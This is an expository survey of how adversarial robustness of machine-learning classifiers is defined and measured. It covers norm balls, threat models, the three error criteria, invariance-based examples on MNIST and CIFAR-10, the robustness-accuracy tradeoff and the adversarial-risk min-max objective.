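# Definitions of adversarial robustness, and accuracy on FGSM-perturbed test sets as the most basic measure

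## Classifiers, small perturbations and threat models

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning classifier to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. An adversarial example is an input changed in this way so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report on terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates such attacks on simple spam filters back to 2004. Research on the subject grew substantially after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely visible changes to a photograph could make an accurate neural network name the wrong object. Researchers have since measured robustness in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same model.

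A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. An image is represented as a list of numbers, typically between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel if the image is greyscale. The classifier computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Neural networks usually convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label. It is close to zero when the true label has nearly all the probability and large when another label does. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

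For example, suppose an image has three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and its true label is A. A classifier with two possible labels, A and B, computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.6 and returns A whenever z is positive. Here z = 0.2, so the classifier is narrowly correct. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts z to a probability of 0.55 for A, and the loss (minus the natural logarithm of that probability) is 0.60.

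The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number in a chosen set increases. During training, those numbers are the model's weights, here 2, −1 and 1, and the training procedure adjusts them to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, and so needs the gradient with respect to the input. In the toy case this gradient is (−0.90, 0.45, −0.45), so the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a neural network, computes this gradient as easily as the one for the weights.

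Suppose the attacker changes the image by r = (−0.1, +0.2, 0). Using the gradient, the estimated rise in the loss is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The true rise is 0.20 because the slopes change away from the starting point. z falls to −0.2, so the classifier outputs B.

### Norms and norm balls

Whether r was a small change depends on how one measures it. A norm turns a list of changes into one size, and four of them recur in this literature:

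- ℓ0 counts the pixels that changed at all. For r it is 2.
- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.01 + 0.04), or about 0.22.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.2.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given input, where ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The altered toy image lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 but outside the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so a value of ε is meaningless unless the norm is stated. The gap between the two norms widens with more pixels. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, and shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2.

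Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify using ℓ∞ by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not change its answer when no pixel changes by more than that. This argument applies only to pixels and to very small budgets. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, suggest ℓ0 as the more natural choice.

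### How the first adversarial examples were found

Szegedy and colleagues worked in ℓ2. For an image x they picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network return that label on x + r, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. A network either returns the label or it does not, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore minimised a weighted sum instead:

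c · |r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

Increasing c makes the perturbation smaller but puts less weight on reaching the wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the remaining step as a line search for the c that yields the closest adversarial example. Each value tried requires a separate run of L-BFGS, an iterative optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. The search is slow, and its result is approximate because a neural network's loss has many local minima.

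The search succeeded on every image they tried, so accuracy on the altered images was zero for every network and could not distinguish between them. Instead, they reported the average size of the distortion, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or between one and two of the 255 brightness steps of an 8-bit image. For six small models on MNIST, it ranged from 0.058 to 0.14.

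Ranking the six MNIST classifiers by distortion alone makes the least accurate one appear the most robust. That model, a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, needed the largest distortion, 0.14, but got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong. The neural network that needed the smallest distortion, 0.058, had a test error of 1.64%.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried what is now called adversarial training, in which a model is trained on correctly labelled inputs that an attack has altered to fool its current version. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with fresh ones and mixed it into the training set. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a weight penalty, but they saw the gain only when they also perturbed the network's inner layers. L-BFGS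 needed too much computation for the method to be widely used until Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient per image. Vassilev and colleagues still count adversarial training among the three classes of defence that have held up. It usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs and makes training slower.

### Threat models

A perturbation budget is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model even where nobody expects a real attacker, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

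An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack, like the one in 2013). Sometimes mainly one kind of mistake matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

The main distinction in attackers' knowledge is between white-box access, meaning complete knowledge of the model and its weights, and black-box access, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the answers. Vassilev and colleagues put grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but the converse is false. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows everything about a defence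 except a secret that its owner can easily replace, such as a key.

Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than it seems to, because adversarial examples transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training set, then distorted test digits to fool a network trained on one half. Those digits also fooled a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time, and 43% of the time when the researchers enlarged the distortion to 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of that size produced 2.7% errors. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, use full access to it to create adversarial examples, and send them to the real target.

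Most of the literature limits the attacker's changes to a norm ball, which is not meant to describe real attackers. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. Carlini and colleagues defend norm balls because they are exact enough to test a claim against, and because a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic conditions. A model may still fail under those conditions after passing the test.

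### Four choices behind every definition

Any numerical definition of robustness has to settle four matters, and papers often leave one or two of them implicit.

Definitions of adversarial robustness differ in what they count as an error. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three conventions. A researcher can compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with its answer on the original input, with the true label of the original input, or with the true label of the altered input. The three give the same result when the classifier was right on the original input and the change is too small to alter the true label, but they can differ otherwise.

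Another is which perturbations are allowed: the norm and ε, or some other rule, such as that an altered program must still run.

Definitions of robustness also differ in which allowed perturbation they use, which may be the worst one, a random one, or the one that a given algorithm finds. This choice can greatly change the measured accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Deliberate distortions about one-sixteenth that size brought accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap with a short calculation. To first order, a perturbation changes the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of each pixel's change times the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel. For random noise with mean zero, the expected value of that sum is zero. An attacker who knows the slopes can choose the sign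 of each pixel's change so that every term increases the loss.

Random trials are also poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. But the worst perturbation usually takes too much computation to find. Diochnos and colleagues stress that their definitions concern only whether a harmful input exists nearby, and that finding it may be infeasible. An algorithm's failure to find a harmful input is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a proof that none exists.

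Robustness over many inputs can be summarized as the share of inputs on which the classifier stays correct under perturbations of size up to a fixed ε, or as the average size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A few inputs that require very large perturbations can raise this average while barely changing the share.

The main measures in the literature differ mostly in the last three choices. Each measure can be used with any of the three conventions about errors, although the accuracy measures normally use the true label of the original input.

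| Measure | Allowed perturbations | Which one counts | Combined over inputs as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy | norm ball of radius ε | the worst | share of inputs still correct |
| Smallest fooling distance | any size | the smallest that causes an error | mean or median distance |
| Certified accuracy | norm ball of radius ε | the worst, ruled out by proof | share of inputs correct and proved safe |
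| Average-case robustness | a chosen random distribution | random draws | average accuracy over inputs and draws |
| Probabilistic robustness | a chosen random distribution | random draws, with a few failures tolerated | share of inputs within the tolerance |
| Accuracy under attack | usually a norm ball of radius ε | whatever the attack finds | share of inputs still correct |
| FGSM accuracy | ℓ∞ ball of radius ε | the result of one gradient step | share of inputs still correct |

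### Official wording

Government texts leave the definition and measurement of robustness largely open. In the NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe robustness as the property of systems that can withstand attacks, and in one passage they explain it as "worst-case performance", as opposed to accuracy, which is average-case performance. They take the concept from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, where NIST uses a broader definition from an international standard, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Their glossary has an entry for "adversarial example" but none for "robustness", and they prescribe no metric. They note that results from different papers are "routinely incomparable" because they rest on different assumptions and methods.

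The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but its robustness requirement is general. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no metric or threshold, and it gives the Commission the task of encouraging others to develop benchmarks. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that "robustness" in the Act means what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, and that adversarial robustness falls under cybersecurity. They also read the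 Act as slightly stricter about errors and faults, against which systems must be "as resilient as possible", than about attacks, against which they must be "resilient".

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone applying the Act should specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable (the "robustness of what") and under which changes (the "robustness to what"). That would settle most of the four choices, but not whether the test uses the worst perturbation, a random one or one that an algorithm finds. The paper's distinction between adversarial and natural robustness only partly settles that choice.

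Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap, but they are late. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for AI built into regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was made partly so that standards and guidelines would be ready before the duties apply. One international draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, covers statistical methods for assessing neural networks and follows an earlier part on formal methods.

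## What the perturbed prediction is compared with

Diochnos and colleagues give a name and a formula to each of the three conventions about what counts as an error. Let h be the classifier, c the function that assigns every input its true label, x the original input and x′ the altered one. The criteria for a successful attack are then:

- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), whether or not the original answer was right.
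- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), the true label of the original input.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), the true label of the altered input. The error region is the set of inputs on which h and c disagree, and the attacker tries to push x into it.

Diochnos and colleagues trace the prediction-change criterion to Szegedy and colleagues. The corrupted-instance criterion comes partly from work modelled on robust optimisation, the mathematics of choices that hold up in the worst case. Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region criterion because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a mistake on x′.

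Each criterion defines a risk, the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one successful perturbation within distance r:

Prediction-change risk = Pr[some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ h(x)]

Corrupted-instance risk = Pr[some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x)]

Error-region risk = Pr[some x′ within r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

When r is zero, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change risk is zero for every classifier, including one that is always wrong. Worst-case accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk. Each criterion also defines a robustness, which is the average distance from an input to the nearest x′ that meets the criterion.

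All three criteria agree when two conditions hold. If the classifier is right on x (initial correctness), the prediction-change and corrupted-instance criteria are equivalent. If the true label is the same at x and at every allowed x′ (truth proximity), the corrupted-instance and error-region criteria are equivalent.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (*Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, 2018) combine the criteria into a stricter one. They count a perturbation as adversarial only if the classifier is right on x, the true label stays the same, and the classifier is wrong on x′. For images, they define the true label as the one a person would give. Diochnos and colleagues describe this criterion as requiring h(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′), which is not quite the same when there are more than two labels. If a perturbation turns a cat into a dog and the classifier answers "truck", the answer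 differs from both true labels, but Suggala and colleagues would not count the perturbation as adversarial because the true label has changed.

With two labels, A and B, and an original input whose true label is A, the criteria give these verdicts:

| Prediction on x | True label of x′ | Prediction on x′ | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
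| A (right) | A | B | success | success | success | success |
| A (right) | B | A | – | – | success | – |
| A (right) | B | B | success | success | – | – |
| B (wrong) | A | B | – | success | success | – |
| B (wrong) | A | A | success | – | – | – |

### A model with three different robustness scores

Diochnos and colleagues measured how much the criteria can differ on a problem simple enough to solve by hand. The inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and distance is the number of bits flipped. The correct label is given by a monotone conjunction, a function that returns 1 if all the bits in a chosen subset are 1 and otherwise returns 0.

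Suppose the strings have 100 bits, the true label is the AND of the first 10, and a model has learned the AND of all 100. The model is wrong only when the first 10 bits are all 1 and at least one of the other 90 is 0. This happens for about one string in 1,024, so the model's accuracy is 99.9%.

To change the model's prediction, an attacker usually has to turn every 0 in the string into a 1. A random string has 50 zeros on average, so the prediction-change robustness is 50. The corrupted-instance robustness is almost the same, because the original string's true label is nearly always 0 and the attacker again has to make the model return 1.

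Reaching the error region is much easier. The attacker changes every 0 among the first 10 bits to 1, which takes about five changes on average. The true label is then 1, but the model still returns 0. The paper proves that the average number of changes is at most one more than the number of bits in the smaller conjunction, so at most 11 here.

Now replace this model with a perfect one, so that h = c. The error region is empty, no perturbation can reach it, and the error-region robustness is infinite. By the other two criteria the perfect model does badly, since turning on about five bits changes its (correct) answer. The paper's formulas give these values for the two models:

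| Criterion | Flawed model: average flips needed | Flawed model: risk with 5 flips | Perfect model: average flips needed | Perfect model: risk with 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | 50 | below 10⁻²² | 5 | 62% |
| Corrupted instance | just under 50 | 0.1% | 5 | 62% |
| Error region | 5 | 62% | infinite | 0 |

So correcting the model's mistakes makes it ten times less robust by two of the criteria.

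Ordinary learning algorithms can produce such models. FIND-S, a textbook method, starts from the conjunction (AND) of all the bits and drops each bit that is 0 in some training example labelled 1. Diochnos and colleagues ran it on 100-bit strings with 7,232 training examples, 500 times for each of 30 sizes of the true conjunction. When the true conjunction had 20 or more bits, strings labelled 1 were so rare that the training set almost never contained one, and FIND-S returned the conjunction of all 100 bits. Its prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50. Its error-region robustness was about half the number of bits in the true conjunction, or 10 for a 20-bit conjunction.

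A second algorithm builds conjunctions of at most eight bits by swapping bits in and out. For truths of 20 or more bits, its three scores were all close to 4. The choice of criterion therefore affects both the scores and how the two algorithms compare. On a 20-bit truth, FIND-S appears about twelve times as robust as the swapping algorithm by prediction change, but only two and a half times by the error region.

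### When the truth itself fails the test

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, drew the same distinction in learning theory, which studies how many examples and how much computation a learner needs. They call the error-region risk "exact in the ball" because h has to match c at every point in the norm ball, and the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" because h has to return the label c(x) at every point.

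A parity function shows how badly a perfect model can score on the constant-in-the-ball risk. It returns 1 if the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd, and 0 if it is even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a model that computes the function perfectly has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 against an attacker who may flip a single bit, but an exact-in-the-ball risk of 0. More generally, Gourdeau and colleagues note that if the balls around the data points overlap to form one connected region, the constant-in-the-ball risk can be zero only if the true label is the same everywhere.

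The exact-in-the-ball risk can also be the larger of the two, so neither risk bounds the other. If the true label changes inside a ball but the model's prediction does not, the exact-in-the-ball risk is positive and the constant-in-the-ball risk may be zero.

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version, as Diochnos and colleagues do, but they also found that a learner may be unable to keep this risk low. Suppose the true rule is either "copy the first bit" or "copy the second bit", and the two bits are equal in every string that ever occurs. No amount of data can tell the learner which rule is right, and either rule has an ordinary error of zero. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates a string on which the rules disagree. Whatever the learner returns, its expected exact-in-the-ball risk is at least one half under one of the two possible true rules. They extend the argument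 to prove that, without assumptions about how the inputs are distributed, no learner with a feasible number of examples can keep this risk low for any non-trivial class of functions, even if the attacker can flip only one bit.

When labels are partly random, the error-region criterion can also make a classifier's error lower under attack than without one. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Diochnos and colleagues raised this case. Suppose that experts reading the same scan disagree one time in ten, so that even the best possible classifier gets 10% of the test labels wrong. If c(x) means the most likely label, that classifier never disagrees with c, so its error-region risk is zero, compared with its 10% error without an attack.

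### Images whose true class changes inside the ball

The same reviewer mainly objected that the error-region criterion differs from earlier ones only where a small change to an input can alter its correct class, while research on adversarial examples is usually about changes that don't. This is true of the corrupted-instance criterion, but the prediction-change criterion also differs from the error-region criterion on inputs that the model already gets wrong. Diochnos and his co-authors largely accepted the objection in a follow-up, *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018), writing that the definitions coincide in various natural settings such as image classification.

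Whether a perturbed image keeps its true label depends on the size of the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for MNIST digits that an attacker can turn into different digits within the usual budgets. Their algorithm took a test image, searched for the closest image of another digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed when at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

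In the ℓ∞ norm, the algorithm changed the label of 21% of images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. Editing by hand changed 26% and 88% at the same two budgets. When the algorithm could instead alter a few pixels by any amount, it changed the label of 55%, altering an average of 26 pixels in the successful cases. The human labelers were reliable on unaltered digits, agreeing unanimously on 98 of 100. A budget of 0.4 is about a hundred times the 1/255 for which Goodfellow and colleagues had justified the ℓ∞ norm, so it is not surprising that the true label can change within that budget.

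Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model whose developers had proved that it returns the original test label for at least 87% of MNIST test images under any perturbation up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 images that the algorithm had altered within that limit, the model returned the original label 96% of the time and the label that people gave the altered image 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-edited images, it returned the label that people gave 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it concerns the corrupted-instance criterion. The model fails the error-region criterion on many of the images that the proof covers.

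In these failures, the input's true class changes but the model's prediction does not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) called such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples, to distinguish them from the usual perturbation-based ones, in which the prediction changes but the true class does not. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist perturbations within a norm ball were more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers.

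Tramèr and colleagues confirmed this on the images whose label people had changed. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network's predictions matched people's labels on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained with that budget matched them on none. The number of images was small, but the pattern also held across a series of networks trained with budgets from 0 to 0.4, where larger budgets led to fewer matches. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

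The combined criterion of Suggala and colleagues would not record any of these failures, because it excludes every perturbation that changes the true class. It therefore penalizes neither a model that correctly changes its prediction when the class changes nor one that keeps its old prediction. Of the four criteria, only the error region counts the unchanged prediction as an error.

Choosing a smaller ε does not fully solve the problem, because distance in a norm matches human judgement poorly. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is hardly visible. A model that ignores every perturbation of size 19 will miss the pineapple. If the budget is small enough to exclude the pineapple, larger but harmless changes may still fool the model. Tramèr and colleagues also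 prove that finding a distance without this defect is as hard as classification. Such a distance would always place an image closer to others of its own class than to any image of another class, so anyone who had it could classify images perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

The usual budgets are much smaller for photographs, so the reviewer's objection is stronger there. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and its standard ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a model that kept 73.71% accuracy under a strong attack with this budget, the best result at the time. The researchers showed people the 2,629 attacked images that the model misclassified. Judging by the answers, 727 of these images no longer showed a clear object or showed one of a different class.

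That is about 7% of the test set but 28% of the model's supposed errors. Leaving those images out would raise the model's score from 74% to about 79%. The study was small, and people saw only the images on which the model had failed, so it could not find images whose class had changed while the model still returned the old label. The corrupted-instance criterion therefore counted some answers on CIFAR-10 as errors when they were not clearly wrong, and counted answers on Tramèr and colleagues' MNIST images as correct when people considered them wrong.

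The objection is right for most images at small budgets. It fails for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and above, and on CIFAR-10 there are enough exceptions to affect comparisons between the best models.

### Accuracy against robustness

The choice of criterion also matters for a long-running dispute over whether robust classifiers have to be less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used the corrupted-instance criterion and constructed a problem in which robust classifiers provably must be less accurate.

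The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature of the input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the many remaining features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A single one of these is almost useless for predicting the label. But with 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that returns the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time.

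An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the classifier wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore at most 19% accurate under the attack, and one with 96% is at most 76% accurate. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which uses the full distribution to return the most probable label for each input.

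Suggala and colleagues argue that such results come from the definition. The corrupted-instance risk assumes that the label stays the same throughout the ball, so it penalises a classifier for changing its prediction even where the true label has changed. In the example, the attacker turns an input that looks like a typical +1 into one that looks like a typical −1. If the true label of an input is the most probable one given its features, the attack has changed the true label, and the Bayes-optimal classifier is right to change its prediction.

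They prove that their combined criterion removes the conflict. If the Bayes-optimal label is taken as the true label, any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk is Bayes-optimal, whatever the weight. They prove the same for a version of the risk that doesn't require the true label to stay the same, provided that almost no input lies within ε of a point where the most probable label differs. The example of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because almost every input in it lies within ε of such a point.

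The disagreement is about whose label counts as correct. If a person judges the inputs in the example by the strong feature alone, the attack does not change that person's label. The accurate classifier is then fooled, and accuracy and robustness conflict again, even under the combined criterion. Suggala and colleagues allow for this case, in which the reference classifier is not Bayes-optimal and the two terms in their sum favour different classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that real benchmarks may be like this, since models outperform people on some of them, possibly by using fragile features that people do not respond to.

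So redefining success removes the conflict only where the labels people would give are also the best predictions of the labels in the data. The proofs also concern the best possible function, and a network trained on a limited number of examples may lose accuracy for other reasons. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when they trained on few examples, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it when they used the full training sets.

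### What a test set can measure

Despite these arguments for the error region, nearly all published measurements use the corrupted-instance criterion, because a test set provides each input x and its label c(x), but not the label c(x′) of a perturbed input. A researcher can run the model on any x′ to get h(x′), but nobody has yet labelled the image that the attack produced. Attacks generally produce different images for each model, so people would have to label a new set for every model and every attack. Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to label a few hundred digits.

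Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, defines all three risks and finds the corrupted-instance version easier to work with than the error-region version, because the true class is usually not accessible outside the training set. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, chose the corrupted-instance version for the same reason. They rejected prediction change, which requires no labels, because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would pass. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, consider the three criteria nearly equivalent for accurate models and small perturbations. They identify accuracy measured under attack as the empirical counterpart of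 one minus the corrupted-instance risk.

For two labels, Liu's chapter includes a formula that connects the corrupted-instance and prediction-change criteria. If A is the model's ordinary accuracy and S is the share of predictions that a perturbation leaves unchanged, then the share of correct answers after the perturbation is

A·S + (1 − A)(1 − S).

An answer can be correct after perturbation because it was right and stayed the same, or because it was wrong and flipped. With A = 95% and S = 80%, the formula gives an accuracy of 77% after perturbation. It holds if the perturbation flips right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is plausible for some kinds of random noise. But an attacker has no reason to correct a model's mistakes, and one who flips a fifth of the right answers and leaves the wrong ones alone reduces accuracy to 76%. Liu states the formula for any number of labels,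 but with more than two, a wrong answer can change into another wrong one, in which case the formula overestimates accuracy.

Diochnos and colleagues separate the definition of robustness from the methods for estimating it, and accept that the other criteria, including the corrupted-instance risk, may approximate the error-region risk when the true label at x′ is unknown. The quality of the approximation depends on how often the true label changes within the budget, which only people can check. The CIFAR-10 researchers propose that people identify attacked images that have become ambiguous or changed class, and that benchmarks exclude them. If people inspect only a model's errors, this removes unfair penalties but not undeserved credit. To find failures like those on MNIST, people would also have to inspect altered images on which the model still returns the original label.

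## Worst-case accuracy and the smallest fooling perturbation

Worst-case accuracy and the smallest fooling distance both usually rest on the corrupted-instance criterion, and a single curve contains them both.

### Adversarial risk and the min-max objective

Adversarial risk is the expected loss when an attacker replaces each input with the worst point in its norm ball:

Adversarial risk = E[ max of loss(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

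Here y is the true label of x, and E is the average over inputs drawn at random from the data. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the maximum is 1 whenever the ball contains a point that the classifier gets wrong. With this loss, adversarial risk equals the corrupted-instance risk, which is one minus worst-case accuracy.

The three-pixel image from the earlier example, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), has true label A, and the classifier returns A whenever z = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.6 is positive. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the attacker does the most harm by lowering the first and third pixels by ε and raising the second by ε, which lowers z by 4ε. At ε = 0.1, z falls from 0.2 to −0.2 and the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80. This is the highest loss in the ball, so the image adds 0.80 to the sum used to compute the adversarial risk and counts as an error in worst-case accuracy. Neural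 networks have no such simple formula for the maximum loss, and finding it exactly usually takes too much computation.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made adversarial risk the goal of training. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss on unaltered inputs. They looked instead for the weights that solve

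min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. In their experiments S was an ℓ∞ ball. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, which they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

Adversarial training alternates between the attacker's inner maximisation and the trainer's outer minimisation. Earlier adversarial training with FGSM fits the same scheme, but it maximises a linear approximation of the loss instead of the loss itself. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and projects the result back onto the ball of allowed perturbations after each one.

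They write that a model whose adversarial risk nearly vanishes is perfectly robust to the attacks in S. Strictly, a small adversarial risk only limits the share of inputs that an allowed perturbation can fool. With the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the true label, a misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because its true label has a probability of at most one half. Each input that can be fooled therefore adds at least 0.69 to the sum, so the share of such inputs is at most the adversarial risk divided by 0.69. For example, an adversarial risk of 0.05 guarantees a worst-case accuracy of at least 92.8%. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, the risk would have to be below about 0.00007 for this bound to rule out every failure.

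The guarantee holds only if the algorithm has found the true maximum in each ball. Otherwise, the computed risk is too low, and a small value does not show that the model is robust. The guarantee also covers only perturbations in S and inputs drawn at random from the data. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, stress that the usual robustness score is an average over the data, not a worst-case guarantee. An attacker who can choose the starting image needs only one on which the model fails.

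A large adversarial risk is harder to interpret. Suppose a model classifies 99 out of 100 inputs correctly under every allowed perturbation, but the worst perturbation of the remaining input gives a loss of 50. Its adversarial risk is at least 0.5, although its worst-case accuracy is 99%. Papers therefore usually report accuracy, even when the model is trained with the logarithmic loss.

### The distance to the nearest adversarial example

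The smallest fooling distance of an input x is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier h answer wrongly:

d(x) = min of ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ y

If the classifier already gets x wrong, d(x) is zero. Carlini and colleagues list the mean or median of d(x) over all inputs as the other common definition of robustness, alongside the worst-case loss. The average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 was an early estimate of this kind.

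For the toy image, the attacker has to lower z by 0.2. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that does this changes every pixel by 0.05. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation lowers only the first pixel, which has the largest weight, by 0.1. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight and has length 0.2/√6, or about 0.08.

Bastani et al. (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, called this distance pointwise robustness, but measured it to the nearest input that the network classifies differently, so an image the network already misclassifies can still have a large distance. They also proposed adversarial frequency, which is the share of inputs whose distance is at most ε, and adversarial severity, which is the mean distance among those inputs.

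Software can rarely compute the distance exactly. If an attack finds a fooling perturbation of size 0.03, the distance is at most 0.03, but a smaller perturbation may exist. Measured distances are therefore upper bounds that depend on the search. Bastani and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples from the L-BFGS search of 2013. The training appeared to improve robustness when they measured distances with L-BFGS, but not when they used their own, more accurate search.

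### One curve for both measures

A ball of radius ε contains a fooling point exactly when the nearest fooling point is no more than ε away. Worst-case accuracy and the smallest fooling distance are therefore linked:

Worst-case accuracy at ε = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

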